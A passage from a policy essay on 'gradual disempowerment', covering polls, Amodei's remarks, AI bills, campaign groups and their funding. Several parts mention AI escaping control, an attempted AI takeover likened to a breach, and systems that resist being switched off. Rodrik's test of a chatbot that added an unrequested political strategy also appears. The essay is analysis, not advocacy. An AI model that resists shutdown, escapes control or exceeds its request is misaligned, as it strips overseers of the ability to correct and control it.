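An incident in which machines escape control could still help a slower problem by getting people to talk about human control in general, and some evidence from the autumn supports this. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 73% called hacking a high risk of AI, the largest share for any risk. People becoming unable to decide things for themselves without AI was rated a high risk by 62%, including majorities of both parties, compared with 33% for human extinction.

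In November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to an idea it described as widespread at Anthropic: that people should leave some decisions to AI once it is far more intelligent than they are. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had already written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Amodei called it absurd to attribute the idea Axios described to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* gives his longer answer, in which he distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car. This answers his critics but not Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people lose influence mainly as AI takes on more and more of these tasks.

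Amodei also complained that rivals say AI should be "just a tool" without changing their products. He has a point about the remedies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mostly proposes limiting how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, which would not stop an insurer from replacing its staff with a system that is merely cheaper.

The bills in Congress have the same limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The closest any of them comes to addressing gradual disempowerment is a clause in the SAFE AI Act that would let officials require "meaningful human oversight" when companies develop new models, but not when hospitals and lenders use them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,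 2026), House members have also formed a caucus that will respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any malfunction.

Even a ten-year pause might not stop the slow process. Nautilus interviewed two researchers who propose replacing today's AI chips with ones that can run existing models but not train new ones. Under their proposal, companies could keep handing work to the models they already had.

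Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics, told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* that people talk about rogue AI but not about AI taking over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". An OpenAI employee, speaking in a personal capacity at Harvard, gave a reason in a lecture published as Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. The speaker said that officials make AI policy amid one emergency after another. That month's was a set of security flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's core software, and the speaker expected another the next month. Officials could decide each one wisely, the speaker said, and still end up with a future nobody wanted.

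Crowding out a slow harm is a mistake only if that harm deserves the attention. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, argued in lectures this autumn that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He sees a high risk of a real one within three years. Anyone who agrees with him can reasonably think gradual disempowerment should wait.

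On the evidence so far, the public kept worrying about slower harms after the breach and the alarm that followed. But these events drew officials' attention away from those harms, and their proposals mostly deal with the kind of danger that had just made the news.

### Who campaigns on it

Tobacco control lasted because funded organisations kept working between scares. AI also has many campaign groups, but most groups focused mainly on gradual disempowerment are research groups, such as the ACS Research Group, which Kulveit co-founded.

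Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for its protest on 20 October, including the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. At the start of December it began a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP. That movement had a demand anyone could repeat and filled New York's Central Park in June 1982, but it faded within a few years. Irreplaceable also asks for more than most Americans want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most would slow AI down but very few would stop it completely.

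Stop the AI Race wants a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports about 100 protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in November, with rallies planned in some twenty cities. By comparison, more than a million people joined the school strikes on a single day in 2019.

The campaign that comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment may be Ekō's petition *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). It calls for people to stay in control of the decisions that shape their lives, and for governments to protect human work, creativity and relationships. Yet it opens with AI systems that resist being switched off, presumably because an off-switch is easier to picture than a gradual loss of control.

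Unions encounter the problem in individual workplaces. Since 2024, National Nurses United has protested against hospital software that the union says overrides nurses' judgement, a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Parents' groups such as Common Sense Media focus on children's use of chatbots.

Walker found that American citizens' groups often depend on patrons, and many AI safety groups do too. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, got much of its money from a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Unions are funded by their members' dues, and Public Citizen refuses corporate and government money. The publicity for the October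 walkout lists Irreplaceable's partners but not its donors.

AI companies also fund political campaigns. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the main donors to a rival group, Leading the Future. Hashim and colleagues expect far more AI money in the 2028 election than in the midterms. Britain's health department once paid for most of ASH's work on smoking, and ASH had to be careful about criticising the department. Groups that take money from an AI company may also have to be careful about criticising that company.

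### Carriers that AI could weaken

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace workers to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They add that AI could give governments more influence over what citizens think and do, making it harder for people to organise. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would damage the things that kept older problems on the agenda, such as unions, which lose dues when their members lose their jobs.

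Symbolic events depend on the news media. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. Fewer clicks mean less income for the newspapers that send reporters to hearings and conferences. Pictures have also become less convincing as evidence. According to Smith (2026), the AI100 panel concluded that AI has ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy. Viewers in 1985 had little reason to doubt the map of the ozone hole, but a company can now dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

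Expert networks could weaken too. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes testing a colleague's claim that AI would now do better than the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, the body whose estimate of the lives at stake had helped settle the Reagan administration's argument over CFCs. He asked a chatbot for options to put to the president on an imaginary shortage of care workers, and it wrote a costed memo and added a political strategy he had not requested. Rodrik worries that people who delegate such work will stop understanding it. Officials would then have fewer experts able to tell them that the chatbot was wrong.

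According to Infobae, the AI100 report cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. Hearing about job losses is different from losing a job, and the effect of a single message may soon wear off. Still, the result is bad news for campaigners, because lost jobs are the easiest part of gradual disempowerment to explain. Chooi told CBS News that many people feel powerless over the problem because solving it would take a whole society's effort.

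Outside the laboratory, the opposite has happened. Americans heard more about AI replacing jobs in 2026 than in any earlier year, and they passed those 40 ballot measures and joined walkouts. The experiment could still be right about most people, since a campaign needs only an active minority. AI might also help people take part. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, British participants preferred group statements drafted by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

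Growing use of AI may quiet public concern more than despair does. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе* describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. People who used AI more tended to trust its answers more. If use creates trust, concern would shrink as reliance grew, but people who already trust AI may simply use it more. Young Americans don't fit that pattern. They use chatbots more than older Americans do, yet 65% of those under 30 in the October poll said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.
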